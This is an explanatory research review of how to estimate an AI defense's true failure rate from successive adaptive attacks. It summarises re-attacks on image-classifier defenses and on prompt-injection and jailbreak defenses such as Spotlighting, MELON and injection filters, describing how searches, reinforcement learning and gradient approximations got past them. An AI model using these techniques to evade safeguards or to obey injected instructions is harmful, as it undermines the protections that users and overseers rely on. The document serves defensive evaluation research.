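# Extrapolating a defense's true failure rate from successive rounds of adaptive attack

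## What is a defense's true failure rate?

A defense's true failure rate is how often the strongest possible attack would get past it. In AI security, a defense is any measure meant to stop people from making a model misbehave, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or giving it standing instructions before every conversation. Testers attack a defense and report how often they succeed, but later attackers with more time or a better idea often achieve a higher success rate. Nobody can measure the true failure rate directly, because nobody can try every attack, so the practical question is whether testers can estimate it from the failures they have already found.

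Developers increasingly stack safeguards in layers, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) judge a defense by how it copes with unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, but a test can only include attacks that somebody has already thought of.

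### Attacks and threat models

The typical attack on an image classifier is the adversarial example, an input altered, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. A common example is a stop sign doctored so that a car's vision system takes it for a speed limit sign. Language models face other attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was built to refuse, as when a user passes off a request for weapons advice as research for a thriller. In prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an incoming email that gets the model to forward the user's private messages to a stranger.

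Which attacks count depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. For an image classifier, the assumptions might be that the attacker wants any misclassification, knows everything about the model, and may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works. It also advises developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense operates, as cryptographers have long done.

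An attacker who knows the defense can do much more than one who doesn't. A static attack, such as a list of old jailbreaks from a public benchmark, is fixed in advance without regard to the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on two defenses against prompt injection: Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks have also defeated many other published defenses.

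### From one attack to the strongest

Such tests are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of targets on which a given attack succeeds. A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to one forbidden request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, an ASR is the share of goals met, however many attacks it took to meet them, so it rises when the attacker gets more tries. If a single try works with probability p, and tries are independent, at least one of N works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and N = 392, that is 98%. One study they re-examined had allowed its own method 392 responses per request and reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for a rival method that it scored on a single response. The notation ASR@N shows how many tries the attacker had. The *International AI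 Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the success of sophisticated attackers at about half, given 10 attempts, which is an ASR@10.

Real attackers can also switch methods. Let A be a set of attacks and K the number of targets. The leakage of the defense under A is

L(A) = (1/K) × (number of targets that at least one attack in A breaks).

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured this quantity under the name Union Coverage. It tested the small open model Mistral-7B on 100 harmful requests using PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAIR comes with three alternative sets of instructions for the rewriting model. Used separately, with three refinement steps, they got Mistral-7B to comply with 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests. Together they succeeded on 88%, because each worked on requests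 where the others failed.

An average over attacks can hide this. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used eleven attacks on models that read both images and text. Against the best single filter, the average attack succeeded on 17–20% of targets, while the leakage was 66% on one model and 82% on the other. In one comparison, changing a setting in a defense lowered the average from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the leakage from 81% to 83%, so a developer who watched only the average would have kept the change.

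The true failure rate takes this to its end. It is

L* = sup L(A), over all sets A of attacks that the threat model allows,

where the supremum is the smallest number that no L(A) exceeds. With K targets it is a plain maximum, and at most K attacks are enough to reach it, one for each target that can break at all. The trouble is that nobody knows which K.

Adding an attack to A can only raise leakage or leave it level, because every target that was already broken remains broken and the new attack may break others. So L(A) ≤ L* for whatever set the testers tried, and every test gives a lower bound on L*. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) made this point for image classifiers, defining the true risk with a supremum over all small changes to an image. Error on an ordinary test set is an unbiased estimate of error on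 new data, but error under a particular attack is a downward-biased estimate of the true risk. The paper called the size of this gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

The inequality holds only if the defense stays the same and the judge identifies successes correctly. If a developer repairs the defense, the repaired version has its own L*, and testers have to run the old attacks on it again. The judge is often a language model. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 independent tries at a target that never breaks. The measured leakage can then exceed the true leakage.

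Finally, the threat model has to be specific enough to define L*. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the threat model needs a limit on tries, or a probability above which a target counts as broken. Otherwise a target counts as broken if the chatbot has any chance of complying. For image classifiers, a limit on pixel changes determines which attacks are allowed. For language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always allow any input, then find that they want to exclude some, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker already has. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about the L* of the same chatbot without either having made a mistake.

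### Four rounds against one chatbot

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100 forbidden requests. Testers attack in rounds. Each round is one campaign that involves new people, uses new methods, or follows a repair. In this example, nobody repairs anything between rounds.

| Round | What the attackers do | Newly broken requests | Cumulative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run a static list of published jailbreaks | 5 | 5% |
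| 2 | Run a program that rewords each request | 12 | 17% |
| 3 | Run the same program with ten times as many tries | 0 | 17% |
| 4 | A new team spreads each request over a long conversation | 40 | 57% |

Plotting the last column against effort gives a discovery curve. (One can also draw one for the number of distinct successful attacks.) After round three, the last column seems to have leveled off, since ten times the effort had not raised it. An analyst might well have reported then that the defense fails on 17% of requests.

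The analyst should have written that the defense's failure rate is at least 17%, and that more rewording is unlikely to add much. Round three is good evidence for the second claim, but hardly any evidence about long conversations, which belong to another attack family (a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism). Fitting a curve would not have helped, because the textbook formula for a process that levels off, c(1 − e^(−bt)), fits the points 5, 17 and 17 about equally well with a ceiling c of 25, 40 or 100.

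Flat stretches of both kinds occur in practice. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes an automated method, TAP, that refines its prompts step by step. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third, as happens when one family of attacks is nearly exhausted. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. The defenses that broke did so in a single step, after a long period of probing with almost no result. The weakest broke at step 39 and the most durable of them at step 277, while two others held to the end. These curves track the severity of the worst leak within one campaign, so they are only loosely comparable to the invented example, but anyone who stopped at step 200 would have overestimated two defenses.

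### Sampling and searching

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of requests, but not for a change in the attack. For 17 failures in 100, the correctly calculated 95% interval runs from about 11% to 26%, and round four's 57% is far outside it. If the developer had picked another 100 requests of the same sort and run the same attacks, leakage would probably have landed within the interval.

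In general, random testing can miss failures that an attacker would find. Consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a tester who tries a million random inputs has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure. An attacker can instead start from an input that nearly works, watch how the model responds, change something and try again. The rarity of the failure protects the system only if those responses don't show the attacker how to get closer to it. A mean over a few hundred samples can estimate average performance, but worst-case performance is a maximum, and averaging more samples does not estimate it. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works.

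### Shares, counts and chances

A defense's "failure rate" can refer to any of several numbers. One is leakage, which is a share of a fixed list of targets and so cannot exceed 100%.

The number of distinct attack families that work can change independently of leakage. Round four added 40 broken requests with one family. A fifth round might find three new families that break only requests already broken, which would leave leakage at 57% but give whoever repairs the chatbot three more families to fix. The number of successful individual attacks is even less closely tied to leakage, because it grows with the number of attempts. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but this does not show that Spotlighting is weaker. A count can also grow without limit. In the mathematical model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*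 (2026), where attackers find exploits while defenders patch them, one setting gives an expected total of 34 exploits, and doubling the abilities of both sides makes the expected total infinite.

A defense's true failure rate can also mean the chance that a real attacker succeeds in deployment, which depends on who attacks, what they want, how many tries they get and what they know. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that evaluators include part of this in the threat model, as a probability distribution over attackers' goals. The invented chatbot's leakage on the test is 57% regardless of who attacks it in deployment. But few attackers will succeed if most want answers to the 43 unbroken requests or have never thought of long conversations, and nearly all will if someone posts the method online and most visitors want an answer to the same broken request.

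The available statistical tools estimate different quantities in this group. Software reliability growth models, which engineers fit to the times at which testers found faults in a program, forecast how many faults remain and how soon the next will appear. Unseen-species estimators, developed for animal and plant surveys, can estimate how many kinds of attack nobody has seen yet, or the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation is of a new kind. Scaling laws for attack budgets forecast how ASR@N on a fixed set of targets changes as one attack gets more tries. When a test produces no failures, statistical methods can give an upper bound on the chance that one attempt succeeds, but the bound applies to deployment only if real attackers behave like the testers.

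None of these is L* as it stands. If a defense doesn't change, its discovery curve of leakage never falls and never exceeds 100%, so with unlimited effort the curve must approach some level, its asymptote. But that asymptote can be below L*. If attackers had only tried rewording, the chatbot's curve might have stayed at 17% forever. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that repeated testing and repair will eventually deal with every attack in a finite set, provided that each unrepaired attack's chance of discovery in any round never drops below some fixed level above zero. The conversational attacks didn't meet this condition in round three, because nobody was looking for them. The central questions are therefore whether a discovery curve can be extrapolated to its asymptote from the first few rounds, and what would justify treating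 that asymptote as the true failure rate.

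## What happened when published defenses were attacked again?

In five studies from 2017 to 2025, researchers attacked batches of published defenses again. The studies covered 52 defenses, counting a few twice, and the researchers broke or weakened 50 of them. The other two failed about as often as their developers had said they would. Most of these defenses therefore have a failure rate from early tests and another from re-attack, which give at least two points on a discovery curve. If the early rate reliably predicted the later one, a developer could correct a new defense's results without waiting for somebody to break it.

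### Attacks that got stuck

By 2017 researchers had largely failed to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so some tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Two of the ten were neural networks that learn to tell altered images of handwritten digits from ordinary ones. Each caught about 98% of the altered images when the attacker did not know about the detector, but none when the attacker knew about it and searched for images that would fool both it and the classifier. The informed attacker had to alter the images only about 10% more. Of the ten detectors, five gave no protection against a fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

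The results depended heavily on the search objective. The most obvious objective often made a detector look much stronger than it was, because the search missed adversarial examples that existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified a common reason for such failures.

The usual attack on an image classifier relies on the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would raise the classifier's error. The attacker shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A defense can make this attack fail without removing any adversarial examples, by making the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues call such a gradient obfuscated.

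Defenses can deprive an attacker of a useful gradient in several ways. Thermometer encoding replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Some defenses transform the image at random before classifying it, and a gradient calculated for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

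Athalye and colleagues found ways around all of these. Suppose a defense cleans the image with a function g and then passes it to a classifier f. Cleaning barely changes the image, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can use the approximation

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker runs the real defense forwards but calculates the gradient as if the cleaning step were not there. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds an image that fools the model. For thermometer encoding, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that resembles the encoding. Against a random defense, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Against a defense that uses a long computation, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the computation would leave unchanged.

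"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that they withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven obfuscated their gradients, and six of these failed completely and one partly. One of the six randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over random draws of the resizing and padding reduced the accuracy to zero.

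Thermometer encoding did best when its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made during training. They reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. In the developers' own tests, adversarial examples made on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, further than the attack with full access to the defended model. An attacker with full access can do anything that a less informed one can, so the full-access attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed.

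Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense's robustness was real. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the list doesn't cover every case of obfuscation, so passing it doesn't prove that a defense is robust.

### A second adaptive round

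In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that developers had tested almost no new defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-attacked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and lowered the performance of every one. They write that almost all thirteen had already faced adaptive attacks, although their case studies describe three that had no real adaptive analysis.

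The developers had often made small mistakes when testing their defenses. Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its developers tested it by averaging the results of several weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead calculated the gradient through the blending, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 44%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defense. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses a separate detector for each class of image. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the wrong label the classifier has chosen, but the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels at once. A better-aimed attack lowered accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

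The re-attack on Ensemble Diversity, which trains several models to disagree in their errors, is the best record of a discovery curve in these studies. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in steps and noted the accuracy after each. Here it is as a failure rate, the share of test images that the system gets wrong under attack:

| Change to the attack | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Developers' own test, with 10 iterations | 52% |
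| Steps three times as large | 74% |
| 50 iterations | 80% |
| 250 iterations | 90% |
| More than 250 iterations | 90% |
| Three repeats for each image | 93% |
| A different algorithm on the images still unbroken | 95% |
| Several repeats of that algorithm | 100% |

The curve levels off at 90%, which Tramèr and colleagues correctly took as a sign that 250 iterations were enough for that attack. But the defense's true failure rate was ten points higher. Part of the difference came from restarting the attack from other random points. The rest came from an algorithm that starts with a heavily distorted image the system already gets wrong and moves back towards the original.

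No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This makes extrapolation harder, because much of the rise in failures came from someone reading the code and noticing what the last attacker had missed, and that kind of effort has no obvious unit of measurement.

### Language models

Developers of language model defenses often went back to testing with static attacks. Nasr and colleagues judge that this testing is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

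*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses that Zhan and colleagues considered representative and practical. The attacker had full access to the model and the defense. Each attack used about half an hour of computing to search for a string of text that would make an AI agent obey the injected instruction. The search was tailored to the defense. Against a detector, for instance, the string also had to make the detector classify the text as harmless. One detector had caught 61% of the original injections, but it caught 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on another.

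All eight defenses ended with attack success rates above 50%. On an agent built on the small open model Llama3-8B, the average success rate across the six defenses tested there rose from about 4% to 72%. The attack succeeded less often on 16 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, at 31% against one defense and 44% against another. Zhan and colleagues suspect that AgentDojo's longer texts made the search harder.

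Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, used larger models and more kinds of attack. They picked twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, and attacked them in four ways:

- A gradient attack, similar to the one that Zhan and colleagues used. They found such attacks unreliable on language models and used this one on a single defense.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposes a prompt, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Training on 32 sessions for each target makes the attacker better at that defense.
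- An evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far and another scores the results, for up to 800 queries.
- A contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human participants.

They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

Some of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested rely on a prompt. The search beat two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, more than 95% of the time. Another, RPO, is a standing instruction that its developers had optimized against jailbreaks. It failed on 96% of requests under the gradient attack and 98% under reinforcement learning. Training a model on known attacks did no better. The developers of MetaSecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's static prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other trained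 defenses, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

Four defenses were filters that try to recognize malicious text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In these tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. The filters also blocked much harmless work. The agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard.

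The last two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel hides a key in a test prompt and rejects any input that stops the model from repeating the key. Its developers reported that it missed almost no injections, but an attack using reinforcement learning got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the injected text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about this design. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the design, it soon wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and success rose to 95%. MELON had not changed, so the 19-point increase came from the attacker's knowledge of the design.

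A defense's failure rate also depended on the underlying model. The search beat Spotlighting 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% of the time on GPT-5 Mini. With no defense, attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who moves a defense to a new model therefore can't assume that its failure rate will stay the same.

The contest and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a defense, a model and a task. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and each one was broken by at least one person. Three people attempted all 29; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison puts the search at some disadvantage, because it had one run at each scenario and its results varied a lot between runs, while up to several hundred people each had a fresh start. Even so, a tester with only the search would have concluded that 69% of these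 scenarios could be broken, when all of them could. Most human attempts also failed, and fewer than 1% of submissions worked against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini.

### Early rates against later ones

The table compares early and later failure rates for the cases with clear figures. Some of the early rates come from the defenses' developers, and the rest come from later attackers who first ran an older or less informed attack.

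| Defense | Early failure rate | Source of early rate | After re-attack | Re-attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors of altered digits | about 2% | Re-attackers | 100% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 20% | Developers | 70% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 54% | Developers | 91% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 67% | Developers | 100% | Athalye and colleagues |
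| Cascade adversarial training | 84% | Developers | 85% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 43% | Developers | over 95% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup Inference | about 43% | Developers | 56% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | Developers | 99.8% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | Re-attackers | 68% | Tramèr and colleagues |
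| Six defenses on a Llama3-8B agent, average | about 4% | Re-attackers | 72% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Spotlighting | 1% | Re-attackers | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | Developers | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | 0% | Re-attackers | 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MELON | 23% | Re-attackers | 76%, then 95% | Nasr and colleagues |

A defense's early failure rate is a poor predictor of its later one, and no fixed multiplier converts one to the other. Error-correcting codes and Mixup Inference both started at about 43%, on the same set of images and with nearly the same limit on pixel changes, but error-correcting codes ended above 95% and Mixup Inference at 56%. Two other defenses started at 50% and ended at 99.8% and 68%.

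The reason the early attack failed seems to matter. With error-correcting codes, the software took logarithms in a way that made the gradient numerically unstable, and once Tramèr and colleagues removed that step, the defense had almost no robustness left. Mixup Inference was applied to an adversarially trained model, which kept its own robustness when the blending stopped helping. We can't tell these two situations apart from an early failure rate.

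The developers' claims held up for two defenses, both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for the standard version, which still failed on 53% of images in their table. The other was cascade adversarial training, whose developers had already attacked it with a strong method and reported that it failed on 84% of images, so a re-attack could not have raised the rate much. Nobody in these studies re-attacked a defense with a low reported failure rate and found that the rate stayed low.

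### Using the record as a base rate

One could still use the record more loosely, as a base rate. If re-attackers have succeeded against 50 of 52 defenses, a new defense will probably fail too. But selection could inflate that rate, because researchers may choose defenses that look breakable and may not write up attacks that fail.

Researchers may leave some failed re-attacks unpublished, which would make the published success rate too high. Suppose they publish every successful re-attack but only a fraction q of the failed ones. The published odds of success are then the true odds divided by q. This record has 50 successes and 2 failures, or odds of 25 to 1, so the true odds are 25q to 1. If researchers had published only one in ten failed re-attacks, the true odds would be 2.5 to 1, and 71% of re-attacked defenses would still have fallen. For that share to drop to half, researchers would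 have had to leave 24 of every 25 failed re-attacks unpublished. Tramèr and colleagues state that they reported every defense they had initially selected.

The choice of which defenses to attack is harder to correct for. Carlini and Wagner attacked defenses from the earliest papers, and Athalye and colleagues attacked every defense of one kind at one conference, so they had the least room to choose. Together they broke or weakened 17 of 19 defenses. If those 19 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of defenses that hold would run from about 1% to 33%. The real uncertainty is larger because seven of the defenses shared the same flaw, so they are hardly independent.

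Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses more freely. When two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one, so their thirteen defenses show a variety of ideas and were not meant as a representative sample. Not all of their targets looked easy. They expected to break one easily, but at first they thought Asymmetrical Adversarial Training would resist their attacks because its developers "seemed to have done everything right."

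The effect of selection is clearer in the defenses the researchers left out. Athalye and colleagues omitted two defenses from the same conference that came with mathematical guarantees. If those count as survivors, the share that fell drops from seven in nine (78%) to seven in eleven (64%). Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction can't add an action to an existing plan, so their attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They named three such defenses. If all three had held, the record would have been twelve broken out of fifteen. Nasr and colleagues add that these defenses suit only a limited set of tasks, which is a reasonable argument for excluding them from that study. But their exclusion makes the base rate weak evidence about defenses that restrict what an agent can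 do.

The record is good evidence about one kind of case, in which a developer reports that a filter, a prompt or extra training cut failures to 1 or 2% on static attacks. The closest precedents are Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign, and adaptive attacks will probably produce a far higher failure rate. The selection objection does not weaken this conclusion much, because defenses like these failed however the researchers chose them.

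The record is much weaker evidence about a defense that several independent teams have already attacked with full knowledge of its design, because almost none of the 52 defenses had faced such attacks before the re-attack. Some safeguards from 2025 and 2026 that withstood long tests would be a closer comparison, but there are few of them.

Even for the defenses that were broken, the later results are only lower bounds on the true failure rate. Tramèr and colleagues stopped work on Mixup Inference because the attack took so much computation, and thought that more repeats would probably have lowered the defense's accuracy further. Nasr and colleagues believe that their search would also reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget.

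## How is the strongest attack sought, and do results level off?

Results level off in some cases. Researchers publicly attacked two image classifiers for years, and the measured failure rates rose by only two or three percentage points after the first serious attempts. For a few small networks, mathematical proofs establish the true failure rate exactly or within a narrow range, and good attacks measured rates close to it. Language models lack most of the features that made this possible. In 2026, AI agents also began to write attack algorithms stronger than the published ones.

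### The steps of an adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation begins with the threat model, because it determines which attacks count. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep something secret from the attacker, as encryption does with its keys, if the defender can easily replace the secret and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

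The evaluators then look for the component that the defense relies on. Tramèr and colleagues started each re-attack by reading the defense's paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable. Switching off parts of the defense also helps. If the developers attribute the robustness to randomness, an evaluator can hold the random choice constant and attack again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

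Next comes the objective, the quantity that the search tries to increase. The usual choice for image classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how it can mislead. A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can bring p so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein took a published classifier with almost no usable gradient and divided its scores by a constant. That alone made the standard attack much more effective. They also proposed an objective that rescaling cannot affect:

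(max z_i over wrong labels i − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_i is the score of label i, y is the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the value, because the constant cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The value is positive only when the classifier picks a wrong label.

The search for the strongest attack needs enough iterations and several starting points. Carlini and colleagues expect a search with full access to the model to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations for small photographs and pixel changes of at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, although some cases have needed a million. Attacks that can only query the model often need more than 100,000 queries.

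A failed attack may only mean that the attacker made a mistake, so the evaluators have to test the attack as well. Carlini and colleagues list results that a working attack should produce, including these:

| Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|
| Success never falls when the attacker may change the image more | Every smaller change is still allowed |
| Success reaches 100% when changes are unlimited | The attacker can swap in an image of another class |
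| Many small steps do at least as well as one large step | A longer search can correct its course |
| Full access does at least as well as limited access, image by image | The attacker can ignore the extra information |
| Random changes reveal no adversarial example that the search missed | A directed search should beat blind luck |
| A new attack breaks a model already known to be weak | A badly designed attack would fail against any model |

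Some of these checks can expose an impossible claim without any new attack. If each pixel may move halfway across its range, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, and the classifier can only guess. A developer who reports better-than-chance accuracy with that much change allowed must have used a faulty attack.

The last decision is when to stop. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and treating the attack as finished if its success rate doesn't rise. But this test checks only one attack at a time, and the main search against Ensemble Diversity passed it while underestimating the defense's failure rate by ten percentage points. Evaluators therefore need several attacks that work in different ways, since nearly identical attacks will miss the same images.

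Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defenses that would satisfy every item on their checklist, and they note that some of the strongest known defenses do not satisfy them all.

### What a fixed suite of attacks can catch

All this takes skill, and even developers who tried to follow the checklist sometimes got it wrong. Croce and Hein put this down to the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defense. Their answer was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, so it measures leakage. The four are:

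- A gradient search on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search on the new objective, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help, and never uses a gradient.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published non-randomized classifiers, and for all but one it produced a higher failure rate than the developers had reported. The typical increase was about four percentage points, but it was more than 10 points for 13 of the models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, the two rates differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had restarted their own attack 180 times. The suite also produced higher failure rates than reported for all nine randomized models tested, with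 increases of more than 10 points for seven of them.

Each of the four attacks did badly on at least one model. Against one classifier of small photographs, the cross-entropy search produced a failure rate of 11%, while the search on the new objective produced 100%. Across all the models, the cross-entropy search trailed the best attack by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70, FAB by up to 59, and the search on the new objective by up to 12.

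Similar failure rates from different kinds of attack are better evidence of a limit than a flat curve from one attack. Against a well-known adversarially trained classifier of photographs, three gradient-based attacks each reached a failure rate between 55.2% and 55.8%, and combining them with Square Attack, which needs no gradient, gave 56.0%. But matching results from similar attacks can mislead. On one classifier of handwritten digits, the same three attacks reached 5–6%, while Square Attack reached 12%.

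RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy that any attack is known to have reached, so a gap between the two shows what AutoAttack missed. In April 2026, the two figures were identical for 83 of the 99 models on its main list and differed by at most 0.13 points for another 11. These counts somewhat overstate AutoAttack's reliability, because identical figures may only mean that nobody has tried harder to break the model.

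For the other five models, the gap ran from 0.4 to 11 points. The largest was for a version of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that breaks up the gradient. AutoAttack gave it a failure rate of 81.5%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack helped raise that to 92.6%. Results from AutoAttack's four attacks had differed widely on this model, a sign that the suite was missing some successful attacks.

Another model consisted of an existing robust classifier with added layers that solve a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the new model's accuracy was almost five points higher than the original's. When attackers made adversarial examples on the original and used them against the new model, its accuracy was about two points lower than the original's. A third defense, MeanSparse, would have ranked first on the leaderboard based on its AutoAttack result, but an attack that approximated the gradient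 through its added component moved it to second place.

A suite of attacks fixed in advance cannot include one that depends on how a new defense works. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) studied defenses that run their own optimization on each input before classifying it. Under attacks tailored to each defense, none was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed model, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect. Developers can also tune a defense to a known suite, deliberately or not. Croce and Hein therefore proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest attack.

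### Two classifiers under public attack

The longest records come from two contests. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits in *mnist challenge*, and one for small photographs in *cifar10 challenge* (2017). Attackers could change each pixel of 10,000 test images by up to 30% of its range for the digits and 3% for the photographs. The organizers kept the networks' weights secret at first and released them in late 2017. After that, the highest failure rate anyone had reached was:

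| Date | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017, organizers' own attack | 10.38% | 52.96% |
| August 2018 | 11.21% | 55.29% |
| End of 2020 | 11.96% | 55.96% |
| August 2021 | 12.00% | 55.96% |
| April 2026 | closed in 2022 | 55.96% |

The photograph figures from 2020 on come from Croce and Hein and from RobustBench. All the rates include images that the classifiers get wrong without any attack, about 1.5% of the digits and 13% of the photographs.

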